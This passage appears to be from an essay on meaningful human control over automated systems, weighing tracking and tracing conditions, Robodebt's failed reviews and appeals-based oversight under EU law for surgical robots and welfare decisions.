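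Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to identify such cases in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** It is possible to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

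A milling robot that can't distinguish a tendon from bone doesn't track the surgeon's reason for sparing the tendon. The surgeon can make up for this by holding the tendon aside, so the robot and surgeon together may meet the tracking condition where neither would alone. The tracing condition fails if the only responsible person is a surgeon who has never learned how registration can go wrong, even if that surgeon is named as the overseer.

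Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, so a pacemaker might meet both for years without a clinician watching. Approval doesn't guarantee either condition, since a surgical robot might meet neither even if a surgeon approves every stitch. The conditions are therefore better suited to judging a whole arrangement than an approval button. But both can be met to different degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't provide a way to measure whether a hospital has met either one sufficiently.

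### What might justify an overseer anyway

One reply to Green is that poor oversight often reflects poor conditions. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Different targets might have produced much better oversight. Green could answer that the same agency promised the oversight and set the targets, which is why he wants someone outside the agency to approve the arrangement.

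Training and design can also help. The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of the system failing and, when time allows, having them record a decision before they see the machine's. Explaining the machine's recommendations is riskier. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. A maker that adds such explanations to help surgeons interpret the output, as Article 14 requires, could make them worse at rejecting it when it is wrong.

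Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard for people subject to automated decisions, though she finds that EU law does not sufficiently address its quality. Someone who loses a benefit needs a person who can hear their side, explain the decision and reverse it. Appeals also reveal mistakes the first reviewer missed, when the people affected notice them and complain.

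This is a strong argument for having a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to approve each decision in advance. An agency could let software make routine decisions and assign its staff to appeals, where they would have more time and would hear from the person affected. Surgery leaves less room for this arrangement, because a successful appeal can restore a benefit with back payments, while a surgeon who answers for a bad cut can only try to repair it.
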